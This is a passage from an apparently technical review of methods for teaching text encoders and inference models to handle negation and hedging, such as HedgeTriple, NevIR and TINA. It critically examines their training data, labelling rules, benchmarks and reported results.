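Truong and colleagues then discarded any rewritten sentence that was more than 60 single-character edits away from the original, which they equate to about ten words. The filter was meant to catch cases like "400 were not dead", which GPT-3.5 wrote as a negation. The original sentence said that the Red Cross reported 400 dead and that Mexican officials disputed the figure, so the rewrite doesn't contradict it. But about half of the original sentences have fewer than 15 words, and the filter allows most of a sentence that short to change. It also can't detect a small edit that fails to negate anything. They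 read samples while improving the prompts, but give no error rate for the finished data.

About 31,000 originals remained, each with four negated and two hedged versions. Combining every negated version with every hedged one gives eight triples per original, and the resulting 248,000 triples make up the HedgeTriple data set.

### The contrastive loss

The training moves the vector of the original sentence closer to that of its hedged version and away from that of its negated version. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is at most 1. If *s*⁺ is the similarity between the original and the hedged version, and *s*⁻ is the similarity between the original and a negated version, the loss for one original is

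L = −log *P*, where *P* = exp(*s*⁺) ÷ [exp(*s*⁺) + Σ exp(*s*⁻)]

The sum runs over the negated sentences in the comparison. When there is only one, each training step raises *s*⁺ and lowers *s*⁻ in proportion to 1 − *P*, so the changes shrink as the hedged version's score rises further above the negated sentence's.

Before the training, for example, the encoder MPNet gave "Global warming is real" a similarity of 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.72 to "There is not enough evidence to claim that global warming is real". If the latter is treated as the hedged version, *P* = 0.48 and the loss is 0.74. After the training, the similarities fell to 0.39 and 0.58, so *P* = 0.55 and the loss is 0.60. The loss went down because the similarity to the denial fell further. The formula sets no target for how close a hedged sentence should be to the original.

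### Is a hedge close to agreement?

Truong and colleagues assume that "I will probably go to school" is closer in meaning to "I will go to school" than "I will not go to school" is. This is hard to dispute, and it suits a search engine, because someone searching for evidence that a drug causes headaches would also want to see a study that found it may cause them.

The same training could harm a system that has to separate established side effects from suspected ones. No triple contrasts a hedged sentence with a firm paraphrase, so the encoder is never trained to tell them apart. By contrast, the volunteers who wrote hedged tweets about drugs labelled them as containing no side effect.

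The list of hedges is harder to defend. It includes "certainly", "undoubtedly" and "surely", which make a claim firmer, and "impossible", "unlikely" and "doubtful", which can turn it into a denial or something close to one. Whether the result is a hedge often depends on how GPT-3.5 used the word. "It is impossible to say whether the plane is flying" is a hedge, but "It is impossible that the plane is flying" is a denial, and the training would pull it towards the original. If the prompts used all the words equally often, each word accounts for roughly 230 of the finished sentences. Truong and colleagues don't report how many of these failed to hedge the original.

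The list of phrases may have had the side effect of making it harder for the encoder to learn the spurious correlation that every "not" signals a contradiction. By my count, 32 of the 45 printed phrases contain a negation, such as "not entirely sure" or "no idea", so many hedged sentences contain a "not" and still count as close to the original.

### NevIR and three other tests

The main test was NevIR, which Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme (2023) built from pairs of CondaQA passages that differ in a negation. In one passage about coins, for example, steel replaced nickel everywhere except the United States and Canada, and in the other it replaced nickel there too. Paid workers wrote a question for each passage that the other passage could not answer. For the coin passages, the questions were which countries did not replace nickel and which did.

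A model gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the right passage higher for both questions. Random ranking would get 25 per cent of the pairs right (½ × ½). Many encoders do much worse because they give the two passages nearly identical vectors and rank the same one higher for both questions. Three people who each tried ten pairs got all of them right.

Truong and colleagues used three more tests:

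- ExcluIR has questions that exclude something, such as which films an actor appeared in apart from a named one. Random ranking scores 50 per cent.
- Cannot compares the encoder's similarity scores for pairs of sentences with reference scores.
- M3-Counterfactual does the same for altered biomedical statements. The reference score is 1 for a hedged version, 0 for a "no evidence" version and −1 for a negated one.

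M3-Counterfactual is the only one of the four that deliberately includes hedges, and it makes the same assumption as the training data. It assigns full agreement to statements altered with "might" or "certainly", so an encoder that could not tell a hedged statement from a firm one would not score any lower.

### What the encoder gained and lost

The table compares MPNet and HedgeMPNet, which is MPNet trained on HedgeTriple, with two other encoders trained on negation. Jina's encoder was trained on about 50,000 triples, and NegMPNet is MPNet trained on about 80,000 sentence pairs. The general scores come from MTEB, a standard collection of 56 data sets.

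| Test | MPNet | HedgeMPNet | Jina | NegMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR | 8.10 | 40.56 | 14.61 | 18.08 |
| ExcluIR | 69.29 | 73.09 | 57.36 | 46.76 |
| Cannot | 34.91 | 55.68 | 30.62 | 69.44 |
| M3-Counterfactual | 16.20 | 47.34 | 41.91 | 51.29 |
| Average of the negation tests | 32.13 | 54.17 | 36.13 | 46.39 |
| General: retrieval | 43.10 | 35.75 | 44.81 | 36.12 |
| General: clustering | 43.69 | 36.88 | 37.15 | 38.45 |
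| General: classification | 65.07 | 69.74 | 67.76 | 70.83 |
| General: all 56 data sets | 58.79 | 57.14 | 57.38 | 56.82 |

The improvement on NevIR is impressive. In *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025), the best encoder without special training was GritLM, which scored 39.0 per cent with about 60 times as many parameters as MPNet. HedgeMPNet was not trained on NevIR or ExcluIR, and Truong and colleagues found no exact matches between HedgeTriple and any of the negation tests. The gains are therefore good evidence of transfer to other texts and wordings.

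The overall average fell by less than two points, and Truong and colleagues describe general performance as similar. But the average combines a gain in classification, especially of opinions, with losses elsewhere. The score on retrieval, the task that matters most for search, fell by about a sixth, from 43.10 to 35.75.

Truong and colleagues tried training sets of 10,000 to 200,000 triples. The smallest set already improved the negation scores, and larger sets improved them further while general performance declined. They judged about 150,000 triples to be the best compromise.

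### Negated data alone and hedged data alone

Truong and colleagues also trained MPNet on each kind of rewritten sentence separately to find out what each contributed. The general scores in this table come from a subset of 16 data sets, so they differ from those above.

| Test | No training | Both | Negated only | Hedged only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR | 8.10 | 40.56 | 35.72 | 9.83 |
| ExcluIR | 69.29 | 73.09 | 76.10 | 64.83 |
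| Cannot | 34.91 | 55.68 | 54.89 | 15.28 |
| M3-Counterfactual | 16.20 | 47.34 | 53.17 | 31.31 |
| Average of the negation tests | 32.13 | 54.17 | 55.57 | 29.98 |
| General: retrieval | 48.46 | 34.61 | 30.88 | 48.79 |
| General: all 16 data sets | 60.73 | 57.27 | 56.33 | 61.00 |

They write that combining both kinds of data gives the best performance, but negated data alone had a higher average on the negation tests, at 55.57 compared with 54.17. (The four scores printed for negated data average 54.97, which is still higher.) The combination did better on NevIR and slightly better on Cannot, and negated data alone did better on the other two tests.

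Surprisingly, adding hedged sentences lowered the score on M3-Counterfactual, the only test with hedges, by almost six points. The list of hedges may explain this. It includes phrases such as "not conclusive" and "cannot claim", which mean much the same as "there is no evidence". The training pulls sentences containing these phrases towards the original, but M3-Counterfactual places "no evidence" statements halfway between agreement and denial.

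Training on hedged data alone preserved the encoder's general ability, with an average score of 61.00 compared with 60.73 before training. Hedged sentences helped much less when combined with negated ones. Adding them to the negated data raised the general average by about one point, and retrieval recovered less than four of the nearly 18 points it had lost.

The "hedged only" training also included negation, because every triple needs a sentence for the encoder to push away. Truong and colleagues used the negated sentences from Jina's data, which mostly just negate the verb. The encoder's NevIR score still hardly moved, perhaps because Jina's negations were too uniform to teach much or because there were too few triples. The presence of negation also makes the experiment a poor measure of what hedged sentences contribute on their own.

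### Does variety matter more than quantity?

Truong and colleagues conclude that varied negations and hedges matter more than the number of examples. When they trained MPNet on about as many triples as were used for Jina or NegMPNet, it still did better on the negation tests. NegMPNet had an advantage on Cannot because its training data included part of that data set. Excluding Cannot raises HedgeMPNet's average lead over NegMPNet from about 8 points to 15.

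The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, though, because Jina's encoder is a different type of model and NegMPNet learned from sentence pairs from other sources. A fairer experiment would train MPNet twice on the same originals and the same number of triples, once with all four kinds of negation and once with only "not" beside the verb.

For *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write about 1,500 pairs of questions and passages covering many kinds of negation, including exclusions ("besides"), quantifiers and opposites. They trained an encoder called MultiQA on these pairs, on NevIR's training pairs, or on a mixture of the two. The table shows the percentage of NevIR pairs that it ranked correctly, followed by its score on MS MARCO, a large collection of ordinary search questions. The MS MARCO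 score is the average of 1 ÷ the rank of the first relevant passage, counting zero if none is in the top ten.

| Training data | After 1 pass | After 6 passes | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR | 16 / 0.35 | 54 / 0.17 | 48 / 0.06 |
| Varied negations | 34 / 0.33 | 45 / 0.07 | 46 / 0.03 |
| Mixture | 38 / 0.26 | 54 / 0.03 | 55 / 0.01 |

After one pass, the varied data had helped much more than NevIR's own training pairs, with little extra harm to ordinary search. Further passes improved accuracy on negation somewhat but made ordinary search far worse. These results support the idea that variety speeds up learning, but also suggest stopping early.

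### Why training on negation harms search

Weller and colleagues had already found that training on NevIR lowered scores on MS MARCO. Petcu and colleagues suggest catastrophic forgetting and the narrowness of NevIR as explanations. Van den Elsen and colleagues looked at individual rankings and found that the trained encoder had stopped matching exact terms. When a question was about one well-known person, the encoder favoured passages about others.

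In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small ranking program to put the right NevIR passage above its near-twin. The share of questions for which it did so rose from 52.3 to 56.6 per cent, but the right passage's average position among all the passages that the search had found fell from 4th to 92nd. The training rewarded only the order within each pair, so the program could satisfy it by placing the right passage 100th and its twin 101st.

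When Bian and colleagues added eight other passages per question to the training and labelled them as worse than both twins, the right passage rose to an average position of 3.6. But it outranked its twin for 54.5 per cent of questions, so some of the gain on negation was lost.

HedgeTriple may have a similar weakness, since the sentences in each triple share a topic. Truong and colleagues did not try mixing in ordinary search data, an obvious remedy.

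Van den Elsen and colleagues reduced the damage by keeping the model from the point in training with the best average of NevIR and MS MARCO scores, instead of the best NevIR score alone. For MultiQA, this raised the MS MARCO score from 0.06 to 0.20 and lowered NevIR accuracy only from 50.1 to 48.9 per cent. For MonoT5, a model that reads the question and the passage together, it raised the MS MARCO score from 0.16 to 0.30 with no loss on NevIR.

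They also found that training on NevIR generally did not help with ExcluIR, or vice versa. Only one of their four models, MonoT5, transferred in both directions. HedgeMPNet did well by that standard, although it gained less than four points on ExcluIR.

### Leaving the encoder alone

Because different tasks need different things from an encoder, Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, proposes leaving the model unchanged and reweighting its vectors. Cao takes sets of three sentences (an original, a paraphrase and a negation) and measures how much each number in the vector helps to place the paraphrase closer than the negation. If *v*ₖ is the average contribution of number *k*, its weight is

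*w*ₖ = exp(*a* × *v*ₖ) ÷ Σ exp(*a* × *v*ᵢ)

where *a* controls how strongly the weights favour negation. A search engine would use the weighted vectors only for tasks in which negation matters and the original vectors for everything else, so ordinary search would lose nothing. The difficulty is deciding which tasks those are.

*NSFL* (2026) describes another correction that needs no training. For a negated question, it scores each passage as

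2 × (score for the negated question) − (score for the plain question)

This exaggerates the effect of the negation, much as Yoon and colleagues did when they built training targets for a chat model. It raised paired accuracy on NevIR by 19 to 25 per cent, but NevIR supplies the plain version of each question, which an ordinary search engine would have to generate.

A more practical option is to have a larger model reorder the candidates that the encoder finds. Bian and colleagues combined two recent encoders with keyword search, and this combination ranked only 10.8 per cent of NevIR pairs correctly. They then had Qwen3-14B, an open chat model, grade the top 20 passages from 0 to 4 on how well they met the conditions in the question. Accuracy rose to 59.0 per cent, and the right passages also moved up the list. Passages with the same grade kept their original order. Such ties affected 27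 per cent of the questions and accounted for most of the remaining errors. The method avoids the trade-off with ordinary search but requires 20 extra judgements per question from a large model.

### The same data for a chat model

Truong and colleagues also trained a chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on HedgeTriple. They turned each triple into two yes-or-no questions, one about whether the negated version means the opposite of the original sentence and one about whether the hedged version does. The correct answer is "yes" for the negated version and "no" for the hedged one. These labels are easier to defend than the encoder's, because a hedged sentence is not the opposite of a firm one, even if it does not count as near agreement.

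| Test | No training | Negated only | Hedged only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR | 74.04 | 73.13 | 68.13 | 78.13 |
| ExcluIR | 91.71 | 93.83 | 92.50 | 93.40 |
| Cannot | 44.16 | 63.99 | 53.22 | 60.89 |
| M3-Counterfactual | 56.05 | 68.59 | 69.64 | 76.27 |
| Average of the negation tests | 66.85 | 75.15 | 70.61 | 77.17 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 65.68 | 63.59 | 63.65 | 63.03 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 75.77 | 77.17 | 76.80 | 75.31 |
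| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 75.36 | 66.41 | 70.96 | 67.10 |

The average on the negation tests rose from 66.85 to 77.17, and this time the combination was best. Most of the gain came from the two tests where the model rated how similar sentences were, a task close to the training questions. On the two search tests, where the untrained model already did well, the gains were only four and two points.

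The NevIR scores for Llama are hard to reconcile with other results. Van den Elsen and colleagues measured only 29.7 per cent for the slightly newer Llama 3.1 model of about the same size, and 70.1 per cent for the much larger GPT-4o. They asked the models to sort a list, whereas Truong and colleagues asked which of two documents was more relevant. Either the wording of the prompt has a very large effect on the scores or the two groups counted correct answers differently. The change from 74 to 78 per cent is still informative, but the scores should not be compared with those from other papers.

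The score on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, fell from 75.36 to 67.10. Truong and colleagues examined 100 of the trained model's wrong answers. Usually the model had set up the right equation but miscalculated, or had lost some everyday knowledge about quantities.

They take this as a sign that making a model robust to negation can harm its arithmetic. The training format is at least as likely a cause. The model went through the data 20 times, answering only "yes" or "no", whereas GSM8K requires several steps of written reasoning. Training on hedged pairs alone also lowered the score, by more than four points. A control trained on the same number of yes-or-no questions about something else would show whether negation contributed to the drop.

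Putting examples in the prompt costs less than training and can help a strong model. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't damage other abilities. Van den Elsen and colleagues gave GPT-4o five solved NevIR examples before each question, and its accuracy rose from 70.1 to 76.9 per cent. With examples, the accuracy of the smaller Mistral-7B fell from 46.3 to 39.0 per cent.

### Do current models still need such training?

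Recent text encoders still handle negation poorly. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which is much newer than MPNet, scored 22.6 per cent on NevIR in van den Elsen and colleagues' tests, slightly below chance. Bian and colleagues' low starting score of 10.8 per cent came from a system that relied mainly on an encoder from the recent Qwen3 series.

Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, report a similar weakness, with less direct evidence. They had a language model edit documents to reverse one claim, which produced about 63,000 pairs, and compared the scores that search systems gave to the two versions. The encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher in 56 per cent of pairs, and the typical difference was tiny. Keyword search scored the original higher in 69 per cent of pairs, and in 84 per cent when the edit was very small.

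The search topics were not negated, and both versions of a document are about the topic, so a good search engine might reasonably rank them equally. Keyword search cannot recognise a denial, so it probably favoured the originals because the edits had removed words that matched the search. The result confirms that reversing a claim hardly changes an encoder's scores, but it does not show that keyword search handles negation better. On NevIR, where the question writers could not use words found in only one of the two passages, a simple keyword method scored 2 per cent.

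Large language models do much better when they can read the question and the passages together. Van den Elsen and colleagues measured 77.3 per cent on NevIR for OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers and which they had not trained on negation. Its mistakes tended to be on harder pairs, such as one that depended on whether an "informal exhibition" counts as officially organised. *Rank1* (2025) reports 70.1 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model that also reasons first, and 65.1 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter version. RankLlama, a ranking model about the size of the smaller version, scored 31.6 per cent.

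There is less evidence on hedging. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on short inferences with "might", "probably" and "must". For example, if Savir might be at the party, it does not follow that he probably will be. Each model's score was the lower of its accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "yes" and its accuracy on those whose correct answer was "no". A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and guessing scores 0.5. Only nine models scored above 0.5. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.57 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.46.

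These scores probably understate how well the models handle hedges. On questions without negation, Opus 4.7 accepted 89 per cent of the valid inferences and rejected 87 per cent of the invalid ones. Its score fell mainly because of questions such as "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The expected answer is "yes", but "Savir might be at the party" leaves open whether his coming is probable, so a model that answers "no" may have understood the hedge.

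The questions that ask whether a conclusion is "valid" or "invalid" avoid this problem. The open model Gemma 4 31B was right on almost all of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 88 per cent and Opus 4.7 on 84 per cent. Smaller models often did much worse. Hasan and colleagues obtained these figures with step-by-step reasoning switched off where they could.

The wording of the negation made a larger difference. Sonnet 4.6 was right on 78.5 per cent of questions that used "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 17.5 per cent when the same questions used "not correct" or "not valid". Hasan and colleagues point out that "Is it not correct that …?" can sound like a request for agreement. People might answer it inconsistently too, so part of this gap reflects an ambiguity in English.

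Yoon and colleagues' results are the best evidence that newer chat models still have trouble with negation, since GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 often gave the same answer to a question and its negation. Size helped within the Gemma 3 family, where the 4-billion-parameter model changed its answer on 39 per cent of negated questions and the 27-billion-parameter model on 63 per cent. But the models were more likely to repeat an answer when they were more confident in it, so more factual knowledge alone does not solve the problem. Neither Yoon and colleagues nor Hasan and colleagues tested the strongest models of late 2026.

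These results give little reason to train a large chat model on HedgeTriple. Its yes-or-no questions train a model to compare two texts, which large chat models already do well. Their remaining errors mostly appear when they have to produce their own answers. Training aimed at those errors need not reduce general ability much. Yoon and colleagues' method of exaggerating a model's own response to negation lowered Gemma 3 12B's average on four general tests, including GSM8K, only from 78.04 to 77.68, while ordinary fine-tuning on negated questions lowered it to 76.98.

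## Negated hypotheses in inference data, and how their labels go wrong

To train their encoder, Truong and colleagues only had to treat the negated sentence as further from the original than the hedged one. But a negated pair for natural language inference needs an exact label: entailment, contradiction or neutral. The simplest way to get one is to derive it from the label of the seed example. Noghabaei (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Negation Artifacts using Data Augmentation*, did this with SNLI, the collection based on picture captions, to train ELECTRA-small, a model with 14 million parameters.

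### The two rules

Noghabaei's program edits only the hypothesis. It inserts "not" after an auxiliary such as "is", "are" or "have". If there is no auxiliary, it puts "not" before the main verb, which would turn "A dog plays" into "A dog not plays". It then changes the label if the negation reverses the relation between the premise and the hypothesis. In the one printed example, "A dog is playing in the park" becomes "A dog is not playing in the park", and the label changes from entailment to contradiction.

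The paper does not spell out the other cases, but they follow from what the labels mean. A premise contradicts a hypothesis if it entails the hypothesis's negation, and is neutral if it entails neither the hypothesis nor its negation.

| Premise | Label for "The drug causes headaches" | Label for "The drug does not cause headaches" |
|---|---|---|
| The drug causes severe headaches | Entailment | Contradiction |
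| The drug has no side effects | Contradiction | Entailment |
| The drug may cause headaches | Neutral | Neutral |

Applying the rule in full would also keep a model from learning that "not" means contradiction, because SNLI has about equal numbers of each label and "not" would appear about equally often with all three. Noghabaei also wrote some examples by hand, and these may have been less balanced, since both of the printed ones contain "not" and have the label "contradiction".

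### Results for ELECTRA-small

Noghabaei trained the model three times: on SNLI alone, with the handwritten examples added, and with the automatic ones added. The last column below follows from the other two and is not in the paper.

| Added examples | Accuracy on all 10,000 test pairs | On the 3,620 with "not" or "n't" | On the other 6,380 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 78.2 | 98.9 |
| Handwritten | 91.2 | 85.6 | 94.4 |
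| Automatic | 91.0 | 88.9 | 92.2 |

If accuracy rose by almost 11 points on a third of the pairs while overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points, the model must have lost nearly seven points on the rest. But Noghabaei concludes from the small overall drop that the automatic examples helped with negation and did almost no harm.

These figures are doubtful. Hossain and colleagues found a negation in 1.19 per cent of SNLI's sentences, which would put it in at most about 240 of 10,000 pairs, not 3,620. A search for the letters "not" would also match "another" and "nothing", but hardly often enough to explain the difference. An accuracy of 98.9 per cent on the remaining pairs is also implausible, because the best models of any size score about 92 to 95 per cent on similar datasets. The initial weakness on negation is in question too, because in Hossain and colleagues' tests RoBERTa scored 91.6 per cent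 on SNLI's development pairs and 91.7 per cent on those with a negation.

The scores for each label suggest that the test pairs changed between models, since no single mix of labels produces all three totals for negated pairs. One possible cause is that Noghabaei added handwritten examples to the test pairs as well as to the training data. The paper does not give the number of added examples, and it reports no repeated training runs or tests on another collection. It is a useful illustration of the method but very weak evidence that the method works.

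A model could easily score highly on negated inference pairs if its training and test pairs followed the same pattern. Tan and Blanco found that models fine-tuned on the training data of two negation tests, NMoNLI and ScoNe-NLI, scored over 99 per cent on several parts of those tests. These scores were too high for a meaningful comparison, so Tan and Blanco trained on ordinary SNLI data instead.

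### When "not" does not deny the sentence

The label rule depends on the negated hypothesis being true exactly when the original is false. Inserting "not" often produces a sentence that does not meet this condition.

| Original and edited hypothesis | Can both be true? | Can both be false? | Part of the rule that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The dog is playing" / "The dog is not playing" | No | No | None |
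| "Some dogs are asleep" / "Some dogs are not asleep" | Yes | No, if there are any dogs | Entailment to contradiction |
| "She is happy" / "She is unhappy" | No | Yes | Contradiction to entailment |

If three dogs are asleep and two are awake, "Some dogs are asleep" and "Some dogs are not asleep" are both true. A premise that entails the first sentence therefore does not necessarily contradict the second. The denial of "Some dogs are asleep" is "No dogs are asleep". Hedges cause the same problem, as they did in BERTNOT's training data.

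Noghabaei's own example, "A dog is not playing in the park", is less clear. Taken literally, it can be true of one dog while another plays there, so the correct label is "neutral". But SNLI's pairs describe a single scene, and most readers would assume that both sentences are about the same dog, in which case "contradiction" is correct.

Some labels are correct only if the premise and hypothesis describe the same scene, but that assumption also makes other labels wrong. If the premise is "A man is playing a guitar", an annotator may label "A woman is sleeping" a contradiction because it does not fit the scene. The rule would then label the negated hypothesis, "A woman is not sleeping", as entailed, although the premise mentions no woman.

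Negating the hypothesis can also make a neutral label wrong. In one SNLI pair, the premise is that a smiling woman in costume is holding an umbrella, and the hypothesis is "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". The label is neutral because the costume might not be a fairy's. Negating the verb gives "A happy woman in a fairy costume does not hold an umbrella". The rule keeps the label neutral, but many readers would now see a contradiction, because the woman in the picture is holding an umbrella and only her costume was in doubt.

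Hossain and colleagues' hand-labelled pairs give an idea of how common such errors are. The researchers started with random pairs from SNLI and MNLI, where the three labels are about equally common. If the rule were always right, each label would still make up about a third of the pairs after the hypotheses were negated.

| Label after negating the hypothesis | Rule | People, SNLI | People, MNLI |
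|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 33.3% | 21.4% | 24.0% |
| Contradiction | 33.3% | 41.0% | 47.6% |
| Neutral | 33.3% | 37.6% | 28.4% |

Given how much the totals differ, the rule's label must differ from the human label in at least 12 per cent of the SNLI pairs and 14 per cent of the MNLI pairs. The true rates could be higher, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the totals, or slightly lower if the sampled pairs were not quite evenly divided. People inserted these negations and corrected the grammar, so a program that writes "A dog not plays" would probably do worse.

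### One wrong label in ten

An error rate of one in ten is therefore a reasonable, perhaps optimistic, assumption. At that rate, a batch of 1,000 generated pairs would contain 100 wrong labels. Someone who read 50 pairs at random would expect to find about five errors and might consider the batch good enough.

The harm from label errors depends on where they fall. Suppose the seed labels are evenly divided and all 100 errors come from hypotheses like "Some dogs are asleep". The errors would then all be among the roughly 333 pairs that the rule labels as contradictions, and 30 per cent of those labels would be wrong. Scattered errors would mostly add noise to training, but errors that follow a pattern teach the model something false, in this case that "some are not" rules out "some are".

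A test set built with the same rule cannot reveal these labelling errors. If 10 per cent of its labels were also wrong, a model that judged every pair correctly would score 90 per cent, while one that had learned the rule's mistakes would score 100.

### Ruling out a label instead of choosing one

Helwe, Coumes and colleagues (2022), in *TINA*, derived their labels more carefully. They negate the premise as well as the hypothesis, and they start from a definition of entailment. Premise *A* entails hypothesis *B* if three conditions hold, where θ is a high threshold such as 0.9:

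- P(*B* | *A*) > P(*B*)
- P(*B* | *A*) > θ
- P(not *A* | not *B*) > θ

The third condition means that if *B* is false, *A* is very probably false too.

The first condition alone would let "I play in the lottery" entail "I win the lottery", because playing raises the chance of winning. The second condition rules this out, and the third excludes hypotheses that are likely anyway. For example, washing your hands on Monday slightly raises your already high chance of surviving the flu season, but it does not entail that you will survive.

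Some labels for negated pairs follow from this definition. If "I live in Paris" entails "I live in France", then "I don't live in France" entails "I don't live in Paris". In other cases, the definition only rules out one label. "I don't live in Paris" cannot also entail "I live in France", because P(*B*) is a weighted average of P(*B* | *A*) and P(*B* | not *A*), which cannot both be higher than P(*B*). The right label could still be neutral or contradiction. It would be contradiction if the hypothesis were "I live in the capital of France".

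Helwe and colleagues call these rejected labels. They train the model to give rejected labels low probability, using the unlikelihood loss that BERTNOT applied to wrong words, so nobody has to guess the correct label.

They filtered out ungrammatical sentences, then negated the rest with Hosseini and colleagues' program. This added 233,024 pairs to SNLI and 601,441 to MNLI. The table gives accuracy on Hossain and colleagues' negated pairs, averaged over three runs.

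| Model | SNLI, no added pairs | SNLI, definite labels only | SNLI, with rejected labels | MNLI, no added pairs | MNLI, with rejected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 49.1 | 52.7 | 69.2 | 65.2 | 69.4 |
| RoBERTa | 54.5 | 55.4 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 69.0 |
| XLNet | 53.8 | 56.1 | 66.6 | 67.1 | 70.9 |
| BART | 53.2 | 52.6 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 | 48.8 | 50.9 | 55.4 | 62.2 | 68.2 |

On SNLI, almost all of the gain came from the rejected labels, probably because no example with a negated premise has "neutral" as its definite label, although people chose "neutral" for most such pairs. Training on rejected labels penalises the other two answers but not "neutral". This explanation fits Bhattarai and Erk's finding that neutral pairs were the main difficulty on MNLI.

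The models may also have learned to answer "neutral" whenever the premise was negated. A model that did this, and matched an ordinary RoBERTa on the other pairs, would score about 65 per cent on the SNLI test. Four of the five models scored only two to six points higher. Separate scores for pairs with a negated premise would show whether the models used this shortcut, but Helwe and colleagues do not give them.

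Accuracy on ordinary pairs mostly held up, though BERT lost 2.8 points on MNLI. On RTE, the gains reached 21.6 points, but three of the five models still scored below the 78.9 per cent that always giving the same answer would get.

Training on a small number of human-labelled pairs worked at least as well on SNLI. Hossain and colleagues added 70 per cent of their own negated pairs, about 1,050, to the SNLI training data and tested on the remaining 30 per cent. BERT reached 69.1 per cent, XLNet 74.2 and RoBERTa 75.3. Their test was easier because the training and test pairs came from the same 500 seed pairs. On MNLI, the human labels raised scores only to between 66 and 70 per cent, so wrong labels cannot be the only obstacle there.

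Labels derived by logic can also be wrong if the program negates a sentence incorrectly. Helwe and colleagues found that the program often negated only the first half of a sentence joined by "but". In another sentence, which reported that an actor was outside a cinema, it changed "London's Metropolitan Police said" to "did not say", which leaves open where the actor was. They argue that many of these errors are harmless, but did not test this.

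### More kinds of negation, without labels

Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki (2024), in *Generating Diverse Negations from Affirmative Sentences*, built NegVerse to generate more varied negations than "not" beside the verb. It produces verbal ("didn't go"), non-verbal ("found nothing") and affixal ("unexpected") negations. The system blanks out a word or phrase where a negation could go, such as a verb, a subject or an adjective, and GPT-2 fills the gap. They adapted GPT-2 to this task with only 362 example sentences.

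A filter then removes duplicates and any sentence that differs too much from the original, and a BERT-based detector checks for a negation cue. NegVerse stayed closer to the originals than Polyjuice, an earlier general-purpose system. On SNLI, its average edit distance was 0.200, compared with 0.269 for Polyjuice. But Polyjuice's output was more varied in every comparison, measured by how much the generated sentences overlap.

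The filter does not check whether a sentence denies the original. From "They were cooking dinner and serving it to their guests", NegVerse produced "They didn't care for cooking dinner and serving it to their guests". The new sentence is close to the original and contains a negation cue, but both can be true, since people can cook dinner without enjoying it. Negation by affix raises a different problem. Someone can be neither "happy" nor "unhappy", so a sentence and its affixal negation can both be false.

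Rodriguez Vasquez and Papadaki did not label their output or train a model on it. They note that a negation can keep or reverse a label depending on the task, and that accurate automatic labelling is still needed. Tan and Blanco's good results with affixes suggest that using varied negations could be worthwhile, but only if the labels fit each kind of negation.

### Having another model check the labels

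A developer can also ask a language model to write a sentence that fits a chosen label. *LOGicalThought* (2025) includes one prompt for a hypothesis with one clear negation, whose label "MUST be opposite" to the original, and another for a double negation that keeps the label. The generated sentence may still not fit the intended label, and "neutral" has no opposite. Many researchers therefore have a second model, called a judge, label the new example independently.

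Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, tested how much the choice of judge affects the label flip rate, which is the share of rewritten examples whose new label differs from the original. Five language models rewrote news items, film reviews and SNLI pairs to change the correct label. They could use any wording, not just negation. Fifteen judge models then labelled the rewrites, and 90 people labelled a sample.

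When one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrote 45 SNLI pairs, the share counted as having flipped labels ranged from 60 to 80 per cent depending on the judge model. People counted all 45 as flipped.

Judges from a different model family that had not been trained on the same data set agreed most with people, while those fine-tuned on it agreed least, although they were usually the most accurate on ordinary examples. Even the best judges differed from people by an average of 22.78 percentage points, and Wang and colleagues conclude that fully automatic checking is not good enough.

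The human labels are not fully reliable either. Annotators counted every sampled SNLI rewrite as a flip, for all five models and both prompting methods. Wang and colleagues suspect that this reflects attention to inserted keywords. Agreement between the annotators was moderate, at 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The flip rate also doesn't detect the error in the dog example. If the seed label is "entailment", the rule may assign "contradiction" when the right answer is "neutral". The example still counts as valid because the label has changed. A check for training data has to compare the judge's label with the intended one.

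The choice of judge also affected training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 500 SNLI pairs, then on the same pairs plus their rewrites, with labels from different judges. Without the rewrites, accuracy was 56.2 per cent. With Qwen2.5-7B's rewrites, it ranged from 51.9 per cent with RoBERTa's labels to 65.3 per cent with Mistral Large's. The sentences were the same each time, so whether the rewrites helped or hurt depended only on the labels. The two judges furthest from the human flip rate gave the best results here, which is another reason to doubt that rate.

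Judges are particularly bad at deciding whether two sentences can both be true, which is the question the label rule depends on. Abrishamchian and colleagues had Llama 3.3 negate claims and Gemma 4 check them. Gemma confirmed 82 per cent of the negations on general criteria, such as whether the meaning was reversed. But the two models agreed only about 53 per cent of the time on whether a claim and its negation could both be true, hardly better than chance. Two people also checked 120 pairs of edited documents. One found a genuine contradiction in 90 per cent of them, and the other in 78 per cent.

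Even a fairly good judge discards many correctly labelled examples. From the batch of 1,000 examples with 100 wrong labels, a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time, on good and bad labels alike, would keep 720 good examples and 20 bad ones, reducing the error rate from 10 to 2.7 per cent. It would also throw out 180 good examples to remove 80 bad ones, and the good ones it lost might include the unusual negations that are most useful for training.

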